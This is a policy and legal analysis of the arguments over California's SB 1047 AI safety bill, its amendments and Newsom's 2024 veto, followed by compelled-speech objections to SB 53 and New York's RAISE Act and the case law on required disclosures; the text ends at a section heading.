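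The page wrongly cites *Reno* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* as establishing that programming language is protected speech. *Reno* concerned indecent material on the internet, and *Brown*, from 2011, struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Both protected what people see or read on a computer, but neither decided whether source code or model weights are speech. *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit's encryption decision, would have been much more relevant, though it also allows regulation of what code can do.

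Opponents could still have made a serious free-speech argument, since the bill could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. That argument would have been most plausible for a researcher who wanted to publish weights for others to study, and much less plausible for a company selling access to a closed model without publishing its code or weights. Chamber of Progress did not distinguish between these cases.

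The trade association may not have had much faith in the claim either. It did not mention free speech in its March letter or in the joint veto letter it signed in August. O'Boyle commented on the open letter in September, again complaining that the bill regulated model development instead of bad actors. Most of the page was about start-ups, vague duties and perjury. This is consistent with borrowing the free-speech argument as a tactic, but a lobbyist may also sincerely believe a constitutional argument and still expect legislators to care more about jobs.

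### The open-source argument

Most of the opponents said SB 1047 would damage open-source AI. The journalist behind Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, writing in late July 2024, explained the reasoning more clearly than most of the lobbying letters did:

1. A company that publishes a model's weights loses control of them. It cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.
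2. Someone can fine-tune a copy to remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have shown that this is easy.
3. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for risks from modified copies as well as from its own model.
4. Since the developer could not give reasonable assurance about every modified copy, its lawyers might tell it not to publish the weights.
5. Start-ups and academics who could not afford to train a large model would then lose the free ones they relied on.

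The first two steps were sound, and the third was correct under the July text unless someone fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough to count as the developer of a new one. Removing a model's safeguards, the most important case, takes far less computing than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for it.

a16z confused the issue by claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. If that had been true, the original developer would have had less to fear. The real problem for open models was that small modifications left responsibility where it was.

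Amendments in August helped only partly. *Setting the Record Straight*, by the bill's sponsors, said that responsibility for a model would pass to another developer who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it. This protected small companies that adapted open models, but Meta would still have been responsible for cheaper modifications of a model it had released. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that this standard did not require developers to prevent every harm.

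CalChamber's veto request did not fully reflect that change. The coalition told Newsom that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse and would be "automatically liable" for harm, but later in the same letter it complained about the meaning of "reasonable care". A developer that only has to take reasonable care is not automatically liable. CalChamber made a stronger argument when it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if someone might later add dangerous data to it.

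The fourth step depended on how courts would have answered that question. *Understanding AI* compared a language model to a truck, which is useful even though a terrorist can fill it with explosives. A model that helps attackers may help defenders more, but it was unclear whether a company could use those benefits to justify the risk, so cautious lawyers might well have advised against release. The same article quoted Mowshowitz's reply that if the bill stopped a developer, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". This is persuasive for a model that would help someone kill thousands of people, but less so for one that might contribute to a $500 million cyberattack while also improving everyone's security.

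The fifth step was often exaggerated. The bill would not have covered any Llama model that Meta had released by July. Chilson and colleagues conceded that it would not ban any existing open-source model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". But earlier in the same letter, they complained that computing costs fall so quickly that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. On that reasoning, open models as capable as the best ones of 2024 would soon have been too cheap to train for the bill to cover. The bill threatened open models that remained expensive to train, meaning those near the frontier in later years.

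Some critics were also attacking an earlier draft. The version the Senate passed in May covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have applied to more and more cheap models. Wiener removed that wording in June and added the $100 million minimum. Midha considered the amendment and still predicted that the bill would crush open-source research in the United States, partly because nobody knew which costs counted towards the $100 million.

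The Y Combinator founders also objected to the shutdown duty, which they feared would be a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" because nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. By August this was wrong for modified copies, since the duty covered only those the developer controlled, as a16z itself acknowledged in a letter that month. For unmodified copies, a16z read the July text as requiring a shutdown even if the developer did not control them. *Understanding AI* read it as limited to copies the developer controlled, and the sponsors said the same in August. That reading was more sensible, since the alternative would have required the impossible, but developers had reason to want it in writing.

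Several California Democrats in Congress found the open-source argument convincing. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in an August letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that companies would stop releasing open models if they faced liability. CalChamber (2024) publicised the letter on 9 August. A second letter from members of Congress, also published by the committee's Democrats, added that developers in other states could still publish modified models that Californians could download. Business groups repeatedly cited these politicians, which made the opposition look less like an industry campaign.

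### Which arguments appeared where

The main documents used these arguments:

| Document (2024) | Free speech | Vagueness | Privacy | Open source | Interstate commerce | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, letter, 11 March | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| EFF, letter, 26 March | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Competition only |
| Chilson and colleagues, June | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
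| Y Combinator founders, 21 June | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chamber of Progress, campaign page, mid-2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| a16z, 2 August | Footnote only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R Street and others, 27 August | No | Yes | In a quotation | In passing | No | Yes |
| CalChamber and others, 6 September | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"Interstate commerce" here means a constitutional claim. Several groups complained about a patchwork of state rules, but only a16z argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional on interstate commerce grounds. The marks for the Y Combinator letter are based on ITPro's list of its concerns.

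Economic harm is the only argument that appears in every industry document, and free speech and interstate commerce appear least often. The record offers little evidence that the industry fought SB 1047 with First Amendment arguments borrowed from civil-liberties groups. EFF's letter does not make a First Amendment argument, and only one of the industry documents, a Chamber of Progress page, makes one directly.

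EFF and the industry overlapped most on vagueness, but both also raised privacy. In March, EFF, worried about government power, objected to letting the state demand customer records from cloud providers. In September, CalChamber, whose concern was lost business, said the identity checks used to collect those records would "violate customer privacy and security" and that customers might leave American cloud companies as a result. CalChamber could have taken the point from EFF, but cloud companies would have had to carry out the checks and could easily have foreseen for themselves that customers would object.

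### Shared wording and shared examples

There is clear evidence that the bill's opponents copied one another's wording. NVCA's August letter repeats the warning of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy" from an earlier letter by Chilson and colleagues, and ends with the same offer to find a path forward. NVCA had not signed that earlier letter. NVCA's September request also repeats a sentence from CalChamber's request, though NVCA had signed CalChamber's. The September open letter reuses almost all of the sentence Goldman quoted from a16z in July.

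These sentences are too similar to have been written independently. Someone copied, or several groups worked from the same draft, which is ordinary practice in lobbying. The similarity does not prove that one organisation paid another, or that all 228 signatories of the open letter knew where its wording came from. None of the shared sentences appears in EFF's letter.

The copy of EFF's letter on Context Fund's website is weaker evidence of a connection. It suggests that an opponent of the bill found the letter useful, but an organisation can post another group's public letter without permission or a relationship. EFF and Lengerich also wanted different laws, EFF one about public computing and Lengerich one about independent testing. Chamber of Progress left EFF off its list of opponents, which was correct given EFF's registered position.

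EFF and Chamber of Progress also both used phishing emails to show that a developer cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. EFF took its example from Narayanan and Kapoor, and Chamber of Progress quoted Dean Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, who had imagined an attacker using a chatbot to write to staff at a wastewater plant. Ball might have known Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier example, but phishing is a familiar case of a harmful message that looks ordinary, so he could easily have chosen it independently. Even if he did borrow it, that would not be evidence of contact between EFF and Chamber of Progress.

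The Y Combinator founders' claim about prison may also have come from EFF. In March, EFF complained of criminal penalties for "failing to predict the future correctly". Three months later, the founders warned of jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Their lawyers or lobbyists may have read EFF's letter, which was public by then. The claim could also have come from the bill itself, where any founder whose company might have to sign would have noticed the words "penalty of perjury". Drafts or correspondence could show which source they used, but the dates are not enough to establish it.

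## How SB 1047's sponsor answered and why the bill was vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, answered its critics in three public letters, addressed to the AI community in May 2024, to Y Combinator and a16z in July, and to Representative Zoe Lofgren in August. Whether he was right often depends on when he was writing, because the bill kept changing. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists seven amended versions between 20 March and 20 June, and legislators rewrote much of the bill again in August. Both sides sometimes described an outdated version or provisions that no version contained.

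### Prison for failed predictions

The Y Combinator founders' warning about jail was based on the bill's requirement that developers sign certificates under penalty of perjury. In the April text, a developer claiming that a model was exempt from the safety duties had to certify its reasons. For other models, the certificates covered the developer's yearly compliance and its view of the remaining risk.

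Wiener (2024) replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that only a deliberate lie is perjury, and in July he called the founders' claim "a scare tactic". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) supported his position, and he was right about this at every stage.

The critics were right on a smaller point. The June amendments removed the exemption and, with it, the bill's protection for good-faith errors. That did not make honest mistakes criminal, but a nervous founder would have found the bill less reassuring in July than in April. Brookings also reported a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the perjury clause.

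Wiener went too far when he accused a16z of misleading people by saying that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability". The statement was true, because perjury is a crime. Wiener conceded this in the same paragraph, where he said that only people who lie on purpose would face criminal liability.

### A ban on open source

Critics who said the bill would ban open-source AI usually pointed to the shutdown requirement. In May, Wiener replied that it applied only to models still in the original developer's possession, and that he had "deliberately crafted" it that way. The bill's wording in mid-April did not clearly say so. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", a term that covered almost any individual or organisation. A judge might still have agreed with Wiener, because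 the phrase about custody, control or possession would limit nothing if it covered everyone's computers. But developers who worried about the wording were reading it correctly. Brookings is therefore wrong that the versions before June had "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model.

By early June, the definition named the original developer and operators of computing clusters instead of "a person". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a further exception for models whose licence "was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", which apparently meant a licence open to anyone. The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably complained that this was hard to interpret.

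Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed simpler wording, which they explained in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The new definition covered modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer", but put no such limit on "a covered model". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener said that the amendment made the point "crystal clear". Brookings found the wording ambiguous, and in August legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the other phrase too. That change made the text fully match the intention Wiener had described consistently since May.

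Wiener also called the phrase "kill switch" evocative but misleading. His opponents were not the only ones to use it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, had used it to explain the shutdown duty.

The bill did contain another kind of ban, on releasing some models. The April text told developers to "refrain from" releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause a critical harm. Wiener wrote in May that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". Assembly staff thought "refrain" might only require developers to try, so the June amendments replaced it with a plain prohibition, which made the ban clear. Wiener was more careful in July, when he wrote that the bill did not ban models "above a certain size".

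He also said in July that developers would not need a licence or permission from the government. This was literally true, but under the June amendments they would need an auditor's certificate from 2028.

The ban on risky releases was the more serious problem for open models, because the original developer had to consider what other people's modified copies could do. Some of the best evidence for this objection came from the Assembly staff, who supported the bill. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Staff estimated that this was roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion, according to leaked and possibly unreliable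 figures. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety over such a wide range of modifications. Their remedy was to let the new regulator change the threshold from 2027.

In a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren pressed Wiener on liability for other people's misuse of open models. She also cited a July report from the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, corrected her statement about kill switches but did not answer her point about liability.

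Wiener came closest to answering in the May letter, where he promised to protect open-sourcing "in the vast majority of cases". That was a fair description of the bill, and with it he conceded that a few releases might not go ahead. SB 1047 would have left almost all open-source developers alone, so it was wrong to call it a ban on open source. But the danger to future open models at the frontier was real, and Wiener never fully addressed it in these letters.

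### Start-ups and liability

In May, Wiener wrote that the vast majority of start-ups would have no duties because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill had no such minimum until June, so he was right about the start-ups of 2024 but not necessarily about later ones, for which training would be cheaper.

By July the bill's sponsor could say with more confidence that start-ups were not covered. A company that fine-tuned a covered model could still be covered, but only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, which few start-ups could afford. Brookings lists as a misrepresentation a16z's complaint that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". But the June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so a16z was right on that point.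 Legislators added a $10 million minimum in August.

Wiener's account of when the state could sue was less reliable. He told the two firms that the Attorney General could do so "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the June text did not require harm or an imminent threat for civil penalties, which could reach 10 percent of a model's development cost for a first violation. It did require one or the other before a court could order a shutdown or award damages. Brookings also says that, until August, the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

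The sponsor's argument about existing law was better. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for compensation under tort law, however small the developer. Only the Attorney General could have sued under SB 1047, and only over the largest models. But the bill added to the duties in existing law, so the developers it covered would have faced more liability in total.

### Companies leaving California

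Y Combinator's letter said that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written" and that the bill therefore gave AI companies a reason to leave. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Y Combinator had misread the bill, which contained no exemption for out-of-state companies. But the text did not contain Wiener's "doing business in California" test either, as a16z pointed out in August. If a court had interpreted the bill as Wiener did, a company that moved to Texas would still have been covered if it kept selling to Californians.

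Lofgren worried instead that companies might stay in California but not release their models there. Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from the European Union because of the bloc's rules. Wiener answered that a developer would have to give up all business in the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid the bill. He added that people had made similar predictions about California's data privacy law and had been wrong. That record is good evidence against a general exodus but weaker evidence against what Lofgren described, since Meta withheld one product from Europe without leaving. The bill never took effect, so neither prediction was tested.

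### What the amendments changed

| Change | When | Who had raised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers no longer have to decide whether a model qualifies as safe before training it | June | EFF, California Chamber of Commerce |
| Shutdown duty covers only copies the developer controls | June, completed in August | Open-source developers, California Chamber of Commerce |
| Open-source community gets a seat on the oversight board | June | Open-source developers |
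| Bill excludes harms from publicly accessible information | June, reworded in August | Assembly committee staff |
| Civil liability for false statements replaces the perjury penalty | August | EFF, California Chamber of Commerce, Y Combinator |
| Legislators remove the Frontier Model Division | August | EFF, open-source groups, industry |
| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | August | Open-source groups, a16z |
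| Civil penalties for unsafe practices require harm or an imminent threat | August | Anthropic |

Removing the perjury penalty was the clearest concession to a civil-liberties group, since EFF had objected to criminal penalties in March, but industry had made the same demand more loudly. Maria Bustamante, who summarised the bill's progress for a European legal newsletter, attributes the August amendments to "industry advice". Brookings says Anthropic asked for the limit on when the Attorney General could sue, and considers that limit the most significant change because it greatly weakened the bill's protection.

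The exclusion for public information protects a developer whose model repeats what anyone could read elsewhere, but the committee's explanation suggests that it was not meant as a concession to free speech. Staff were narrowing an earlier version, which had excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. They worried that this would excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because a person could just as easily have picked up a knife, so they limited the exclusion to information. They admitted that the narrower version was imperfect, partly because the public information might itself have come from another advanced AI. The final text addressed this by requiring that an ordinary person could reasonably find the information from a source other than a covered model.

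Removing the Frontier Model Division achieved less than it might seem, because the California Legislature gave the division's power to update the computing thresholds to the Government Operations Agency. A nine-member board would have to approve the agency's rules. One member would come from the open-source community and another from the AI industry, but nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could serve, which partly met EFF's concern about industry capture.

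The final text also partly met the privacy objection. It let companies that rent out computing clusters accept business contact details from a corporate customer instead of identifying an individual. But the bill still required these companies to keep customer records and hand them over on request, and it still did not mention a warrant. It also kept the catch-all for harms of "comparable severity" that EFF had complained about. CalCompute, the part of the bill that EFF most wanted, became a plan for a public cluster that would go ahead only if legislators later funded it.

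Two less-noticed changes would have mattered in a First Amendment case. The yearly audit replaced the certificate that developers would have needed before release, and that certificate was the feature most like a licence. But the final text no longer required harm or an imminent threat before a court could issue an injunction, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to block a release over any violation. That is closer to a prior restraint than what the June text allowed.

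The August amendments also seem to contain a drafting mistake. The final text counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Legislators presumably meant less than $10 million, because the sponsors said that above that amount responsibility would pass to whoever did the fine-tuning. Read literally, the definition would have excluded most cheap modifications, including fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. Developers would still have had to test for the effects of such changes, but the mistake might have given companies releasing open models a useful defence.

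### Misrepresentations and concessions

Brookings published its analysis on 27 September, two days before the veto. It identified four main misrepresentations by the bill's opponents, about how certain developers had to be that a model was safe, what perjury meant, how far the shutdown requirement extended and which developers the bill covered. Brookings thought some of these errors had led legislators to weaken the bill. For example, researchers at Caltech said it was "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, but the text at the time required only "reasonable assurance". Brookings thought this misreading probably helped lead to that standard's removal, and that the replacement was less rigorous but gave developers more legal certainty.

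Critics could reply that if everyone had simply misread the bill, legislators would not have needed to amend it. In the letter published by R Street, the coalition acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted several amendments "in good faith", but maintained that the basic approach was wrong. In a 19 August letter to California Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo praised the new public reporting requirements but still asked legislators to reject the bill.

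Legislators amend bills to win votes or calm people down as well as to fix flaws, so an amendment does not prove that the complaint behind it was accurate. Brookings' account fits the perjury penalty well, because removing it probably made little practical difference, but it fits the shutdown duty poorly, because the wording of that duty was unclear. Assembly staff also agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce that it was confusing to make developers assess a model before it existed. Brookings itself describes as a real problem that the 16 May version let someone modify another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it.

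Some critics kept objecting to provisions that legislators had removed in June. On 19 August, an open-source advocate quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still objected that the bill covered models of "similar performance" and required developers to shut down every modified copy.

### The votes and the letters from Congress

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so Senate opposition had grown even though the amendments weakened the bill.

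Opposition from members of Congress may have contributed to the veto. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August: Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also publicly criticised the bill. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, accused them of obstructing the state while Congress was "mired in gridlock".

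Lofgren mainly argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support the bill. She objected that the bill told developers to consider official guidance that did not yet exist, and that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes instead of existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just published detailed draft guidance, and that waiting for complete standards would mean never passing a law. He also listed nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar problems. The list was a good answer to the charge of neglecting existing harms, but the draft guidance was only a partial answer because developers would have had to plan around a document that could still change.

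In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo added that AI safety was a federal matter. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that this time the state should defer to Congress. Wiener had already told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". In her letters of 7 and 19 August, Lofgren defended open source at length but did not mention free speech or the First Amendment.

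### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He gave these reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous or more so, and the public might feel safer than it was.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.
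- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.
- Regulation had to keep pace with a technology that was changing quickly.
- The bill might hold back innovation that benefits the public.

Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with anyone who said there was no problem to solve. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", particularly if Congress did not act.

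In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the First Amendment, free speech or open-source AI. The closest he came was praising California's "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom" as one reason the state leads in AI. He also did not discuss vague wording, customer records or the shutdown duty.

Newsom's objection about small models had some merit, since the bill's $100 million minimum would have excluded a dangerous model that cost less. Wiener had added the minimum to protect start-ups, which answered his critics' objection but made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's.

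The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The bill regulated a model as a whole because the same model can summarise an email or help someone plan an attack, and its developer can't know in advance which it will do. The two complaints are also in tension, since one calls for a law that covers more models and the other for a law that requires less of the models it covers. Wiener made much the same criticism of the message, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

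### Who persuaded Newsom

One account of the veto is that the technology industry got what it lobbied for. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) mentions the industry's opposition in its headline, and CalChamber thanked Newsom the same day. Newsom's reasons lend this account some support. In June, the Chamber had complained that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", which is very close to his second reason. He also began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

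But Newsom did not adopt most of the industry's case. He said nothing about jail, liability for other people's misuse or companies moving away. He wrote that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. Wiener had told Lofgren in August that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed some or all of the other AI bills he listed. If so, their opposition did not always stop a bill, although SB 1047 may have mattered more to them.

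The members of Congress may also have influenced Newsom. In her August letter to Wiener, Lofgren supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. His staff may have taken the phrase from Lofgren, or both may have found it in a federal document. Both also made the broader argument that regulation should rest on evidence, which Lofgren repeated when she welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*. Newsom did not accept her view that the matter belonged to Congress.

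The influence of industry lobbying on Newsom is hard to separate from that of Democratic politicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna when it asked him for a veto. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff regularly consulted industry, academics and government bodies.

Newsom may also have meant what he wrote in his veto message. In September 2023, a year before the veto, he had ordered state agencies to study AI risks, and the bills he signed are consistent with a preference for rules about particular uses. But a veto message is a public justification, and a governor mainly worried about donors or jobs would probably have written something similar. The most likely explanation is that Newsom already doubted the bill's approach, and that opposition from companies and fellow Democrats made it easier to reject.

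There is little reason to think free speech concerns influenced the governor's veto. Brookings notes that he had signed several bills that month on the use of AI in elections and entertainment. Rules about what people may show in an election restrict expression much more directly than SB 1047 did, so First Amendment worries would have given him more reason to hesitate over the election bills.

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on new safeguards for AI, Axios reported. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, partly because she thought its shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, a concern Newsom did not include in his reasons for the veto.

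## Compelled-speech objections to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group led by Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues how California should regulate frontier models. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, and Wiener amended SB 53 in July to follow it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. Chamber of Progress had called SB 1047 a prior restraint on code in 2024, but the two newer bills relied much more on published safety plans and incident reports. This gave opponents a different free-speech argument, because a duty to publish a document forces a developer to speak rather than preventing it from speaking.

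The change in the bills only partly explains the compelled-speech objections. SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish a safety protocol, and none of the main industry letters objected to that as compelled speech. By 2025 the argument had better precedents. In August and September 2024, as the fight over SB 1047 was ending, the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California laws that required internet companies to report on risks or policies. NetChoice had brought one of those cases.

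### The campaign against the RAISE Act

NetChoice asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act on 17 June 2025. Patrick Hedger, the group's policy director, gave five reasons in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025): a patchwork of state laws, liability for other people's misuse, vague standards, lost innovation and, last, compelled speech. For the compelled-speech objection, he relied on NetChoice's own case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that California compelled speech by requiring businesses to give opinions on the harms their websites might cause. Hedger thought the RAISE Act created the same problem by requiring developers to describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm".

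That comparison overlooks differences between the two laws. The California law concerned children seeing harmful content, so companies had to judge other people's speech. The RAISE Act concerned events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, which a company can plan against without deciding which opinions are harmful. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also don't bind federal courts in New York, which are in the Second Circuit. But Hedger was right that a state can't avoid the First Amendment by calling a law a transparency measure.

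His other four objections could all have come from the SB 1047 campaign. Hedger wrote that nobody blames a software company when a criminal uses a word processor to write a fraudulent letter. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had made a similar argument in 2024 about a ransom note, but the comparison is obvious, so this is weak evidence of borrowing. Hedger also warned of "massive liability based on the actions of others", although Schwartz notes that the Act as signed gives private individuals no right to sue under it.

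NetChoice also signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter to New York's legislative leaders. Four of the other signatories, Chamber of Progress, Engine, R Street and TechFreedom, had joined NetChoice in asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In the New York letter, the coalition argued that testing and yearly audits would slow start-ups, that developers could not foresee every misuse, and that New York would become the national regulator of AI, but it did not mention free speech.

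Two of the coalition's points could have supported a constitutional claim. The signatories suggested that developers might need official approval before releasing or significantly updating a model. Such a requirement would have closely resembled a licence, but they complained only of "friction and delay". They also asked why, if models were so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities. Under strict scrutiny, such an exemption can count against a law because it suggests the state doesn't take its own reasons seriously. The coalition used it only to argue that the regulation was unnecessary.

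On 10 June, the AI Alliance, the open-source coalition launched by IBM and Meta, argued that the developer of an open model cannot control how other people use it, so a duty to anticipate misuse would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state (AI Alliance, 2025). The Y Combinator founders had used the same phrase about SB 1047. The code-as-speech argument applies directly to a ban on publishing model weights, but the AI Alliance did not make it. It also dismissed the required safety protocol as "busy work" that would do little for security, an objection to the protocol's usefulness rather than to compelled speech.

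The American Innovators Network's web page *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warns that "hundreds of thousands" of jobs are at risk, replies to eight "myths", and asks visitors to tell Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. It says that "every startup will eventually be covered" because the bill counted a company's training costs over its whole life. The bill did add up spending on frontier models, so a growing AI developer could have gradually crossed the $100 million threshold. But most start-ups never train a frontier model, so the law would never have covered them. The page's only constitutional argument is that Congress has the lead role in regulating interstate commerce.

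The four documents used these arguments:

| Document (2025) | Compelled speech | Liability for misuse | Cost to developers | Open source | Interstate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance, statement, 10 June | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| R Street and others, joint letter | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NetChoice, veto request, 17 June | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| American Innovators Network, campaign page | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

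Compelled speech was a minor argument in the New York campaign. Although free speech is popular, the American Innovators Network evidently thought that arguments about jobs would persuade more of the public.

### How courts judge forced disclosures

A court first decides whether a required disclosure is commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with a transaction, such as advertising. If it is not, the court usually applies strict scrutiny and the law will probably fail. If it is, the court chooses between two easier tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out:

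- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. The state may require a statement that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

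Judges disagree about when the lenient *Zauderer* test applies. Some use it for factual disclosures in general, while a minority would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements, as in *Zauderer* itself. They also disagree about what makes a statement controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. A year later, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the court said the warning did not make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy".

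Later courts, however, struck down required cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disputed the risk. These rulings are a bad sign for laws about catastrophic AI risk. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their September 2025 analysis of SB 53 that the danger from rogue or deceptive AI was "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts", a statement that a company challenging the law could quote in court.

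Three Ninth Circuit cases are especially relevant. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that required social-media companies to report how they moderated content in categories chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. The trial court had applied *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the categories were so politically charged. It suggested, however, that California could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies.

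The child-safety case that Hedger cited, also from 2024, concerned reports on the risks online services posed to children. The court again applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that a company that labels material harmful is making an editorial judgement about other people's speech.

The climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is the most useful one for AI because the judges treated different kinds of report differently. Business groups had challenged two laws, SB 253 on greenhouse-gas emissions and SB 261 on climate-related financial risks. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes the divided ruling of 9 November 2026:

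| Required report | Type of speech | Test applied | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others in its supply chain | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

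The Ninth Circuit majority compared reports on a company's own emissions to product warnings for investors. It objected to SB 261 because companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their plans. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) calls these "subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject". At this preliminary stage, the court decided only who was likely to win, and the trial court must still hear the full case.

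### Publishing a framework

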